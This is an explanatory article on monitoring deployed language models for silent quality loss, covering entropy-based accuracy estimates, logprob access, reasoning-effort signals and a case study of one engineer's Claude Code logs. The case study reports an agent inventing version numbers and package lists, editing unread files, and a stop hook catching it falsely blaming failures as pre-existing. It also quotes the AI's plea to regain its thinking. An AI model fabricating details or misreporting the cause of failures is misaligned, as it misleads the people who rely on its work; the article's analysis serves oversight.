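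Some of the best evidence arrives too late for a quick alarm. A customer may dispute a refund weeks after an assistant refused it, and a bug in an agent's code may surface months after the tests passed. Recent work looks better than older work because fewer of its failures have been found yet. Suppose staff eventually reverse 5% of an assistant's refund decisions, with half of those reversals made within a week. A chart comparing last week's decisions with last month's would show reversals falling from 5% to 2.5%, although nothing had improved.

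The operator can avoid this error by comparing decisions at the same age, for example by counting only reversals made within seven days of each decision for every week on the chart. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the later half of the evidence. When the complete results arrive, the operator can check them against the judge's scores for the same decisions. If staff reversed many decisions that the judge had passed, the judge passes bad answers more often than the operator assumed, and the earlier quality figures need correcting.

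## Can signals from the model itself stand in for quality scores?

A judge model has to read every answer it scores, which gets expensive on heavy traffic. The deployed model already calculates a probability for each candidate for the next token as it writes. If wrong answers tend to contain less certain tokens, an operator could use these probabilities to estimate quality across all traffic.

The usual measure of this uncertainty is token entropy. If the candidates for the next token have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy is

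$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

in units called nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. For three candidates with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 0.0948 + 0.1498 + 0.1498, or about 0.39 nats. For 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, it is 0.3665 + 0.3612 + 0.3612, or about 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three candidates.

High entropy is not always a bad sign, since a model may only be giving similar probabilities to "big" and "large". The calculation is also approximate, because APIs that share these probabilities return them, as logarithms called logprobs, only for the most likely candidates. *Certain but not Probable* (2025) points out that entropy calculated from such a list is probably slightly too low.

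### From token entropy to an estimate for a slice

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, estimate quality in four steps. The operator first records the entropy at every token of an answer, using the 20 likeliest candidates. The resulting entropy trace is as long as the answer, so the second step reduces it to as many as 17 numbers. These include the trace's mean, maximum, spread, percentiles and total, and some measures based on the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. Third, a small classifier learns from answers already marked right or wrong to convert those numbers into a probability that an answer is correct. Finally, the operator averages the probabilities over a slice:

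$$\hat{A}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\hat{P}(x)$$

where $|D|$ is the number of answers in slice $D$ and $\hat{P}(x)$ is the classifier's probability for answer $x$.

The method uses many numbers because no single one works everywhere. On the MATH competition problems, a wrong answer from Qwen3-4B had a higher maximum entropy than a right one in 92% of random pairs. For Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, the figure was 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

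Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested the method on nine open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten sets of maths and science questions. For each model, they trained classifiers on one to four of the sets and estimated accuracy on the rest. The choice of training questions mattered much more than the type of classifier. When they trained on GSM8K (school maths) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems), the average error was 3 to 13 percentage points for eight models and 15 for the ninth, GPT-OSS 20B. When they trained on two sets of medium difficulty, the errors ranged from 9 to 19 points.

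A classifier needs examples of both success and failure. Training on the worst pair of datasets gave a median error of 0.26. Both datasets were very hard, and the models averaged only 14% accuracy on them. A classifier trained on such questions has few examples of confident, correct answers and misjudges easier tasks.

These errors are large for an operator trying to detect a three-point fall in quality. The experiment compared different question sets, so it doesn't show whether the error is steady enough to cancel out when comparing one month with the next. It also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, far fewer than many reasoning models now write.

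### Why a slice is easier than a single answer

The estimate for a slice can be accurate even when the classifier can hardly tell a right answer from a wrong one. If 70% of the answers in a slice are correct and the classifier gives every answer a 0.70 probability of being correct, the average is exactly right even though the classifier can't pick out a single bad answer. The classifier only has to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers it rates at 0.70 are correct.

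Averaging also cancels random errors. If the classifier's probabilities are typically off by 0.30 in either direction, independently of each other, the average over 400 answers is typically off by 0.015. An error shared by the whole slice does not cancel, however many answers the operator adds. In the tests by Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, how well the classifier separated right from wrong answers explained less than 10% of the variation in its slice errors.

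The method is therefore suitable for charting slices, but not for choosing which answers to send to an expert. If the classifier can't separate good answers from bad ones within a set of questions, its estimate for the set probably depends on the type of question. It could then miss a fault that makes answers worse while the questions stay the same.

### A simpler method with one threshold

Entropy Sentinel builds on average thresholded confidence (ATC). *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced ATC for image and text classifiers. The operator uses a set of marked answers to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of answers below it equals the share that are wrong. The share of unmarked answers below the same threshold is the estimated error rate for that traffic.

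For example, if 200 of 1,000 marked answers are wrong, the operator sets the confidence threshold so that 200 answers fall below it. If 260 of the next 1,000 fall below it, estimated accuracy is 74%. The estimate is right as long as the number of answers below the threshold matches the number of wrong answers, even if they aren't the same answers.

ATC's estimates were usually two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but they got worse on unfamiliar material. On one set of images, the average error was 4.2 points when the test images showed the same subtypes as the training data and 11.4 points when they showed different subtypes. The estimates will probably lose accuracy in a similar way when users bring a new kind of task.

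On the maths and science questions, ATC, the simpler method, did better overall than Entropy Sentinel. ATC based on each answer's maximum entropy had a median error of 0.08 across all the training sets, compared with 0.13 for the main version of Entropy Sentinel. They tied at 0.09 when both used the easy and hard pair. ATC based on mean entropy had an error of 0.15, so the operator still needs marked answers to find out which statistic works. ATC is the sensible first choice for tasks with right and wrong answers.

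### Conversations without a right answer

ATC needs answers marked right or wrong, whereas Entropy Sentinel can also learn graded scores. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used it to predict the scores out of ten that GPT-5.4-Mini, acting as judge, gave to 1,300 replies in real users' conversations. They trained the classifier on ten of the 11 categories of replies and used it to predict scores for the remaining one. At best, such a classifier reproduces the judge's scores, including its errors.

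The predictions correlated strongly with the judge's scores for only four of the nine models (0.79 to 0.91). For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, too weak to distinguish from zero with 11 categories. Even the correlation of 0.79 had a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.94. Good results on maths did not guarantee good results on conversations, as Ministral 3B had an error of 0.07 on the science and maths sets but the worst correlation on conversations.

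The useful statistics also changed. Total entropy was among the best signs of a wrong maths answer, but for Phi-3.5-mini it had almost no relationship with the judge's scores, while mean entropy had a correlation of 0.91 with them. Taken at face value, the positive correlation means that categories with less certain wording got higher marks, the reverse of the pattern in maths. This may be because creative writing leaves many good choices for the next word and a calculation leaves few. If so, a classifier could rank the categories correctly just by distinguishing stories from calculations, and still fail to detect when the calculations got worse.

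### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and treat the share of answers that agree in meaning as its confidence. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, which have not yet been trained for conversation, are well calibrated by this measure. Most deployed models have had further training, so an operator can't assume that they are also well calibrated.

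Agreement may work better than token probabilities on unfamiliar material. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trained an estimator of agreement on maths questions in some languages and tested it in others. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. A variant that relied on token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when transferred between maths datasets, which suggests the relationship between agreement and token probabilities is not stable.

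Answering every request five times costs about five times as much, and an agent that repeats a task might send a second email or place a second order. Repetition is therefore more practical on a small sample or a probe set, where growing disagreement between answers can also be a warning sign. Repetition can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Garg and colleagues tried a related method that estimates the error rate from how often two separately trained classifiers disagree. On Amazon reviews, its estimates were off by 18 points on average, while ATC's were off by less than two.

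### Does the link survive the fault?

These experiments changed the questions but kept the model the same, which Garg and colleagues state as an assumption of ATC. In silent degradation, the model or the way it is served has often changed, and the link between confidence and correctness may have changed too.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 graded answers are right, and that a signal labels 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones "confident". The signal then labels 800 answers confident, of which 90% are right, and leaves 200 unsure, of which 40% are right. A fault later lowers the number of right answers to 600 in 1,000. If the signal still labels the same percentages of right and wrong answers confident, 700 answers now get that label. A classifier that learned the old success rates estimates 700 × 0.90 + 300 × 0.40 = 750 right answers, a fall of five percentage points when the actual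 fall is 20.

The table compares this with the other methods. In its last column, the fault also makes wrong answers look confident 90% of the time.

| Estimated accuracy | Before the fault | Fault, confidence link unchanged | Fault, confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Classifier using old success rates | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| ATC | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 80% | 60% | 100% |

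The classifier understates the fall because the chance that a confident answer is right depends on how many answers are right overall. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this point about judge models, and it also applies to entropy. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids the problem by measuring separately how often right answers are confident and how often wrong answers are. But all three methods show an improvement when the model becomes confidently wrong.

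Serving faults can break the link between these signals and output quality. In Anthropic's compiler bug of 2025, the server sometimes dropped the most probable token. If three candidate tokens had probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the user would get one that had a 5% chance. If the software records the probabilities before it drops the token, entropy at that step is still 0.39 nats. The negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability reveals the fault, because it jumps from 0.11 to 3.00. The main version of Entropy Sentinel leaves out that measure and uses only ten statistics of the entropy trace, so it would detect the fault only if the model became less certain in the text that followed. Anthropic's other token fault gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens, which could have made a stray Thai word look like a confident choice.

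Quality can also fall while the model's probabilities stay the same. If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the assistant's instructions, the assistant will keep saying "30 days" with the same confidence. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabeled data under every kind of change.

A new prompt, answer format or temperature can also cause false alarms by shifting entropy without affecting quality. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro advise retraining the classifier whenever the serving configuration changes, but an operator can do that only after learning of the change.

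Token probabilities can help reveal such changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models. They compared the average log probabilities of the first output token from one day to the next and found 37 suspected changes in just over four months. In controlled tests, the method could detect one extra training step. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year.

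An alarm of this kind shows that something has changed, but not whether answers are worse. The operator can respond by having experts mark a fresh sample and checking whether the classifier still fits. Like other short probes, the test also misses bugs in long sessions. An hourly query would encounter a fault affecting 0.8% of requests about once every five days.

### Which providers return token probabilities?

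Many operators can't use these methods on the reasoning models they rent. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide to the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support that setting, so they return no logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return them only with reasoning switched off.

Access to logprobs can also fail without notice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported server errors on requests that had worked until a few days earlier. Another found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed when asked for two or more candidates per token, even with reasoning off. A monitor should therefore treat missing logprobs as a monitoring fault, not a sign of certainty.

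DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is more open. Its models reason by default, and its *Chat Completions API* offers logprobs for up to 20 candidates per token, with separate lists for the reasoning trace and the answer. The trace's logprobs may be more informative, because a model that has settled on a result in its trace may copy it into the answer with near certainty, whether or not it is right. Operators also need to handle the logprob of −9999 that DeepSeek reports for any token outside the top 20, since one such value would swamp an average.

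Companies that host open-weight models often return logprobs as well. DeepInfra supports up to 20 candidates per token. In their 2025 survey of OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, Chauvin and colleagues got logprobs from 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%). Some returned only five or eight candidates, fewer than Entropy Sentinel uses. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own servers can record as many as they need.

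Without logprobs, an operator can still look for changes in the output. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely. At a temperature near zero, even a tiny change in the model can change which token it returns, so the operator sends these prompts repeatedly and watches which tokens come back. However, the method requires control of the temperature. OpenAI tells developers in its guide to remove that setting when GPT-6 models are reasoning, and DeepSeek's models ignore it, according to the company's *Thinking Mode*.

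## What did one team's logs of reasoning and behaviour show?

Claude Code saves a log of every session on the user's computer, so a customer can study how the agent works without token probabilities or help from Anthropic. On April 2, 2026, somebody filed an analysis of such logs as issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page and warned that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the issue to Stella Laurenzo, who holds that post at the chipmaker. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the issue drew more than 2,200 reactions within days.

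The logs belonged to one engineer, Laurenzo's collaborator Ben Vanik, who published the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). They cover four programming projects from January 30 to April 1, 2026, and contain 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks, each recording one stretch of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the logs and wrote the text, attributing a loss of quality to shorter reasoning.

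### Measuring reasoning that users cannot read

Until March 4, every thinking block in the logs contained readable text. Anthropic then began to hide the text, in 1.5% of blocks on March 5, 58% on March 8 and all of them from March 12. To keep measuring effort, benvanik used the signature, a string of characters attached to each block. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, explains that the signature holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. Encryption roughly preserves the length of the text, so longer reasoning has a longer signature.

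The logs had both a signature and readable text for 7,146 blocks, and only a signature for the other 10,725. In the first group, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, so signature length accounts for about 94% of the variation in text length (0.971 squared). The published estimates work out at one character of reasoning for every 2.65 characters of signature, so a signature of 1,464 characters gives an estimate of 553 characters of reasoning.

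The readable text was probably a summary of the reasoning. As McCanna points out in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, Anthropic's API returns a summary and keeps the original encrypted. The estimates are therefore closer to the length of a summary than to the length of the reasoning. This matters little when comparing months if the ratio stays the same, but all the pairs date from before March 12, and nobody outside Anthropic could check the ratio after that. A new signature format would have changed the estimates even if the reasoning had stayed the same.

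The median estimate was about 2,200 characters between January 30 and February 8. It fell to about 720 in late February and 560 in the first five days of March, and was about 600 from March 12 onwards. Most of the fall happened while the text was still readable, so the evidence for that part does not depend on how well the signature works as a substitute for the text.

### Less reading before each change

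The logs also record what the agent did. benvanik divides the two months into periods labelled good, transition, degraded and late.

| Measure | Good, Jan 30–Feb 12 | Transition, Feb 13–Mar 7 | Degraded, Mar 8–23 | Late, Mar 24–Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | Not given |
| Edits to a file not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | Not given |
| Whole-file writes as a share of all changes | 4.9% | Not given | 10.0% | 11.1% |
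| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

Reads per edit is the number of times the agent opened a file divided by the number of times it changed part of one. Before changing a function, an agent can read the file, the code that calls the function and the tests. If it reads only the file, it may break something elsewhere. Vanik saw the agent insert new code between a function and the comment describing it, a symptom of editing without reading.

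A whole-file write replaces the entire file instead of only the lines that need changing. Visible self-corrections are phrases such as "oh wait" and "let me reconsider" in the agent's output. An interruption means the user pressed a key to stop the agent while it was working. Every measure in the table except whole-file writes had already worsened in the transition period, most of which came before Anthropic lowered the default effort on March 4.

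None of these measures shows whether the finished code worked. The number of files an agent reads before an edit doesn't determine whether the edit is correct. Vanik's logs contain no test pass rates or counts of bugs found later. The closest measure of quality is user interruptions, but those also depend on the user's patience. Signs of frustration appeared in 9.8% of Vanik's prompts after March 8, up from 5.8% before.

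Some of the more striking percentages come from tiny counts. Vanik's use of the word "simplest", in complaints about the agent choosing the easiest fix, rose by 642%. Judging by the published totals, it went from about 4 uses to about 19.

### A count that started with the problem

The most repeated figure was the number of stop-hook violations, which went from zero to 173 in 17 days. A stop hook is a script that Claude Code runs whenever the agent is about to finish its turn. Vanik's script searched the agent's last message for a list of phrases, such as "should I continue", "good stopping point" and "not caused by my changes". If it found one, it blocked the agent from stopping and sent it an instruction to continue.

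The count of zero violations for February is not a proper baseline, because the script did not exist then. Vanik wrote it because of the problem and added each phrase to its list after seeing the agent use it. Running the finished list over the stored messages from both months would have given a fair comparison. The result should be a rate per session, because Vanik was running many more sessions in March.

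The script can also count good behaviour as a violation. Its rule against calling any failure "pre-existing" is based on all the tests having passed before the agent began, so in a project where some tests were already failing, an agent that honestly reported this would trigger the alarm. The totals are also inconsistent, since the five categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176.

### Anthropic's reply

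Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on April 6 under the username bcherny. VentureBeat reports that Cherny thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed its main conclusion. Cherny said that Anthropic had only hidden the reasoning from the interface, which saved time by removing the need for summaries and did not affect how much the model reasoned. Cherny suggested that Claude might have assumed there was no reasoning because it found none in the stored logs.

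That suggestion doesn't answer the point about trace length, because the signature method was designed for blocks whose text was missing. It also can't explain a fall that occurred before Anthropic hid anything. Cherny did not deny that fall, and named two changes that would have contributed to it. On February 9, when it launched Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed the default from a fixed reasoning budget to adaptive reasoning. On March 3 (March 4 in Anthropic's later account), it lowered the default effort to medium, which it considered the best balance of intelligence, speed and cost for most users.

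Cherny said that users saw a dialog about the lower effort and could opt out, and an Anthropic spokesperson said publicly that the changelog listed it, according to Fortune. But one person who replied to Cherny did not notice the change until the output got much worse, and lost about a day's work. Anthropic restored the high default the day after Cherny defended the medium one.

### Turns with no reasoning at all

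A few hours after the first reply, Cherny reported on five sessions that another user had submitted. Cherny said every request in them had used high effort, so the lower default had not caused the errors. In some turns, the model had done no reasoning and the agent had made up details, including a version number for the payment service Stripe, part of a code identifier and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny said the data pointed to adaptive reasoning giving some turns too little reasoning, and recommended a setting that turns it off.

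This is the most direct evidence in the exchange that wrong answers coincided with missing reasoning, because Anthropic could match each mistake to the amount of reasoning on that turn. But Cherny did not say how many turns without reasoning were correct, and the strength of the evidence depends on that number. Suppose the five sessions contained 100 turns and three fabrications. If 40 turns had no reasoning, and reasoning made no difference, all three fabrications would fall among those 40 by chance about 6% of the time. If 90 turns had no reasoning, the figure would be 73%. The second case is possible because adaptive reasoning skips easy turns by design. The user had also picked these sessions because they went wrong.

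The same user then turned adaptive reasoning off and got similarly poor results. In one session the agent corrected itself repeatedly before finding the answer. Either the missing reasoning was only part of the problem, or turning the feature off did not restore the model's earlier behaviour.

Vanik's median could not have revealed these turns, because a turn without reasoning leaves no thinking block to measure. If a model that writes 1,000 characters of reasoning in every turn stops reasoning in half of its turns, the median length of the remaining blocks is still 1,000. An operator therefore needs to track the share of turns with no reasoning as well as the median length of the reasoning in the others.

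### Did shorter reasoning cause the change?

It is plausible that shorter reasoning caused the change in behaviour. According to benvanik, the model uses its reasoning to decide which files to read, recall the project's rules (more than 5,000 words in this case) and catch its own mistakes. Trace length and file reads per edit also fell over the same weeks in February.

But the model may have changed in those weeks too. Opus 4.6 arrived in early February, so the January and February baseline probably includes sessions with its predecessor, and Vanik's figures do not separate the two models. The newer model might read fewer files per edit even if it reasons just as much as the older one.

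The baseline also rests on relatively few edits. The published percentages imply about 1,160 in the good period and about 14,900 in the degraded one. Reads per edit fell by 71%, from 21.8 in the first three days of data to 6.3 in the following week, before Anthropic switched on adaptive reasoning. With swings that large, it is hard to say what a normal week looked like.

Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects. Agents started by other agents made 26% of March's requests. If one agent reads a file and another edits it, a count within each session can record an edit without a read. New projects also need new files, and Claude Code uses the same tool to create files and to replace whole files, so the share of whole-file writes could double without the agent becoming careless.

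The code may have become harder to work on. In the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, one commenter asked whether letting more than 50 agents add over 100,000 lines in a weekend had left the code too tangled for any model to maintain. Nobody has shown that it did, but Vanik had no measure of task complexity that could rule out this possibility.

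There was no control group, and other users' experiences were mixed. Several people in the thread who split their work into small, well-specified tasks had noticed no decline, and one pointed to a public tracker of Claude Code's performance that showed no problem. Another user found that high effort with adaptive reasoning off restored the earlier quality but used up the token allowance 40% faster. This comparison is closer to an experiment than anything in the logs, though it is one person's impression and the user knew which setting was on.

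Vanik, writing in the thread as noxa, said that the poor results had come with effort set to maximum and adaptive reasoning turned off. If those settings were in place from the start, neither of the changes that Cherny named should have affected these sessions, but Vanik did not say when the settings were applied. Vanik also said that reasoning had fallen to about a tenth of its former depth, whereas the published estimates were about a quarter.

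### Errors in the analysis

Vanik also claims that poor reasoning wasted enormous amounts of computing power, because API requests rose 80-fold between February and March while the number of prompts stayed about the same. The February figures can't be right, because they show 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 requests, and every prompt needs at least one request. Most of February's requests must be missing from the count. Vanik marks January as incomplete, saying that Claude had deleted the logs, but treats February as complete. If sessions from early February are missing too, the ones that survive may not be typical of the good period.

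The report's division of the data at March 8 has a similar problem. Over the whole period before that date, the median estimate was 553 characters during working hours and 607 in the evening and at night. Afterwards it was 589 and 485. The report presents March 8, when Anthropic first hid more than half of the thinking blocks, as the turning point, but reasoning had hardly changed on that date.

Claude's authorship of the analysis matters, partly because the engineer who asked for it was tired and already suspected the answer. The analysis gives 5pm as the hour with the least reasoning, but its table has a lower figure for 7pm. It ends with a plea in Claude's voice, "Please give me back my ability to think." Claude had no special insight into the cause, and wrote in the same passage that it cannot tell from the inside how deeply it is reasoning. Most of the measures are simple counts, though,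 so anyone with the logs could check them without relying on Claude's interpretation.

### The causes Anthropic confirmed

Two of the three harness changes that Anthropic blamed later in April happened during the period Vanik's logs cover: the March 4 cut in default effort and the March 26 bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning.

The lower effort had no clear effect on the estimated trace length, which was about 560 characters in the first days of March and 600 after March 12. That would be expected if Vanik had already set effort by hand. The bug fits the logs somewhat better, because an agent that loses context needs more correction, and interruptions almost doubled in the late period, which began two days before the bug. But the bug affected only sessions idle for over an hour, and the published figures do not identify those sessions.

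Neither cause can explain the drop in February, when more than 90% of the estimated fall in trace length happened. Cherny attributed that month's drop to adaptive reasoning, a deliberate change that Anthropic did not include among the faults it confirmed. It is still unclear whether this change made the agent worse at Vanik's kind of work.

Anthropic's findings contradict Vanik's theory that the company was cutting back reasoning when its servers were busy. The company said that it never intentionally degrades its models and that the problems had not affected the API or the systems that run the model. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) says it also denied any connection with a shortage of computing power. The logs give little support to the theory either. The report's main evidence for the theory is that the median signature varied 2.6-fold between hours of the day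 before March 8 and 8.8-fold afterwards. But the later figure is also 2.6-fold without the two hours with the fewest thinking blocks (13 and 50).

The logs show that one engineer's agent was reasoning less and reading less before it made changes, and that the engineer was stopping it more often. They were public about three weeks before Anthropic's explanation. A technology executive told LeadDev that the explanation came some seven weeks after the first confirmed fault. The shift in behaviour was good reason to investigate, even though the report's account of the cause was wrong or unproven.

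A controlled test would have needed a few dozen of February's tasks, each with a copy of the code as it was at the time. Vanik could have run each task several times with adaptive reasoning on and off, using the same model and version of Claude Code, and counted how many of the programs passed their tests. Vanik asked Anthropic to return the number of reasoning tokens with each response, which would have removed the need to estimate effort from signatures.

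## Which signals warn of brittleness before it spreads?

An early warning has to appear while average quality still looks normal. Vanik's logs showed an agent reading fewer files before each edit, and Cherny found turns with no reasoning in another user's sessions. But neither had a continuous record of whether the finished code worked, so their evidence can't show that behaviour changed before quality fell.

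Early warning matters most when a system is brittle, meaning that it still handles ordinary cases but fails when requests become slightly harder or are worded slightly differently. Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of ordinary requests, which make up 98% of traffic, but on only 5% of the hardest requests, which make up the other 2%. Its average success rate is about 93%. If the hardest requests grow to 10% of traffic, the average falls to 86%, even though the system has not changed.

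### Effort that stops rising

Models usually write more on harder tasks, so if the amount levels off or falls as difficulty rises, the model could be giving up. Researchers at Apple reported this pattern in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the model must move a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves, so five disks take at least 31 moves and eight take at least 255.

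The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, each gave 25 answers at each puzzle size. As the puzzles grew, the models at first used more reasoning tokens while their accuracy gradually declined. Near the size at which accuracy reached zero, they began to use fewer tokens, even though most were well below their token limits. This drop in token use was largest for o3-mini and milder for Claude.

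Accuracy was therefore already falling before effort began to decline, so in this experiment lower effort showed that a model had reached its limit but did not warn of it in advance. It could still help an operator, because token counts are available immediately for all traffic, whereas grading answers to hard tasks is slow and expensive.

### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiments had confused a failure to reason with other problems. Some models stopped listing moves, with a note that this was to keep the answer short. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high and the answers took under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

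Another objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actor-agent pairs cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), $N$ pairs can cross in a boat for $k$ people only if $k \ge 4$ or $N \le 2k-1$. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three, so puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible, and even a perfect model would have scored zero on them.

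In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255, too early for the answer's length to explain it. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference.

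Later tests suggest that both sides were partly right. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models Hanoi puzzles and used a panel of language models to identify answers in which the model gave up, citing a lack of space. Such answers made up 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the requested format, so they may have left out many cases in which a model gave up.

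However, giving up did not explain most of the failures on the hardest puzzles. Igbinedion and colleagues trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on successful reasoning that never mentioned a lack of space. On puzzles with seven disks, the rate of remarks about lacking space fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more puzzle out of 30.

For an operator, an answer in which the model gives up is a failure whatever the cause, and a judge model can count such answers without access to the solution. In the untrained GPT-OSS-20B, remarks about giving up became more common as accuracy fell, from a rate of 0.05 at three disks (97% correct) to 0.28 at five (77% correct). These remarks are a more specific sign than a falling token count, but the results don't show that they come first.

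### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

Several newer models keep increasing their effort as tasks get harder. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2's reasoning tokens grew in proportion to problem size on a set of simple computational problems. It solved almost all of them, so the test can't show whether its effort would fall near the limit of its ability. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, found that token use rose steadily with measured difficulty in essentially every model.

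A model can also fail without reducing its effort. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had to translate logic into a form that a computer can check, and it failed the hard items after long reasoning. Effort that stays flat as problems get larger can be harmless. On some problems in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, such as finding the largest number in a list, models were nearly perfect without reasoning and used no more tokens on longer lists.

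How the harness groups requests can also flatten the curve. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave models several questions to answer within one token budget. The link between difficulty and tokens weakened from +0.33 with five questions to +0.11 with 20, where a question's position mattered much more than its difficulty. An operator who starts batching tasks could see effort stop rising with difficulty for this reason alone.

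To use the signal, an operator can chart median effort at each complexity level and watch for a change in the curve. Suppose the medians at four levels are 2,000, 5,000, 9,000 and 14,000 tokens, and after an update the last one falls to 6,000. Experts should then start by checking answers at the top level. It is unknown whether such a change would appear before average quality falls, because all these experiments varied task difficulty and none followed a deployed system over time.

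### Failures among the hardest tasks

A more direct approach is to measure success at each level of difficulty. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, once a puzzle passed a certain size. The paper defines this threshold as the difficulty at which accuracy falls most steeply.

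An operator can find this threshold with probes of graded difficulty, then place most of them just below it, where a loss of ability is easiest to see. If an update moves the threshold to easier tasks, the system has become more brittle, even if almost all current traffic is still below it.

Such a change would barely move average quality. If tasks near the threshold make up 2% of traffic and their success rate falls from 60% to 30%, the average drops by 0.6 points. Tracking these tasks separately reveals this decline earlier, but only because it started there. A fault such as Anthropic's misrouting in 2025 can affect easy and hard requests alike.

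Live tasks are also harder to rank by difficulty than puzzles, whose difficulty is set by a single parameter. Utsho and colleagues found that better performance on one family of puzzles did not carry over to others. A coding probe set is therefore a poor guide to performance on legal questions, and each important kind of work needs its own probe set.

### Falling variety and other failures behind a steady score

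Damage can also concentrate in a group of requests that aren't especially hard. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes seven ways automated decision systems failed while their usual scores stayed healthy.

| Failure | Pandey's example | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Early error carried forward | A system picks the wrong one of two similar client records, and every later step uses it | Odd decisions further along, after several days |
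| Incomplete tool data | A profile service times out and the system uses old or default values | Slow tools coinciding with wrong approvals |
| Loss of variety | A recommender shows repetitive content | A count of different outputs per session |
| Inconsistent entry points | The same access question gets different answers through the website and the API | Pairs of equivalent requests |
| Wrong explanation | A risk system flags the right cases but gives location as the reason | Removing location barely changes the result |
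| Shortcuts under load | A system skips data gathering to meet a time limit | Delays coinciding with worse outcomes |
| Wrong target | A ranking system gains clicks while users lose trust | Falling retention, several weeks later |

Pandey draws the examples from systems handling around a billion events a day but gives no measurements from them. The experiments use simulated data, including for the result Bajaj cites as empirical, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while output diversity fell 6.5-fold. The two papers are also not fully independent, since Bajaj discloses that Pandey helped check that study's incident labels.

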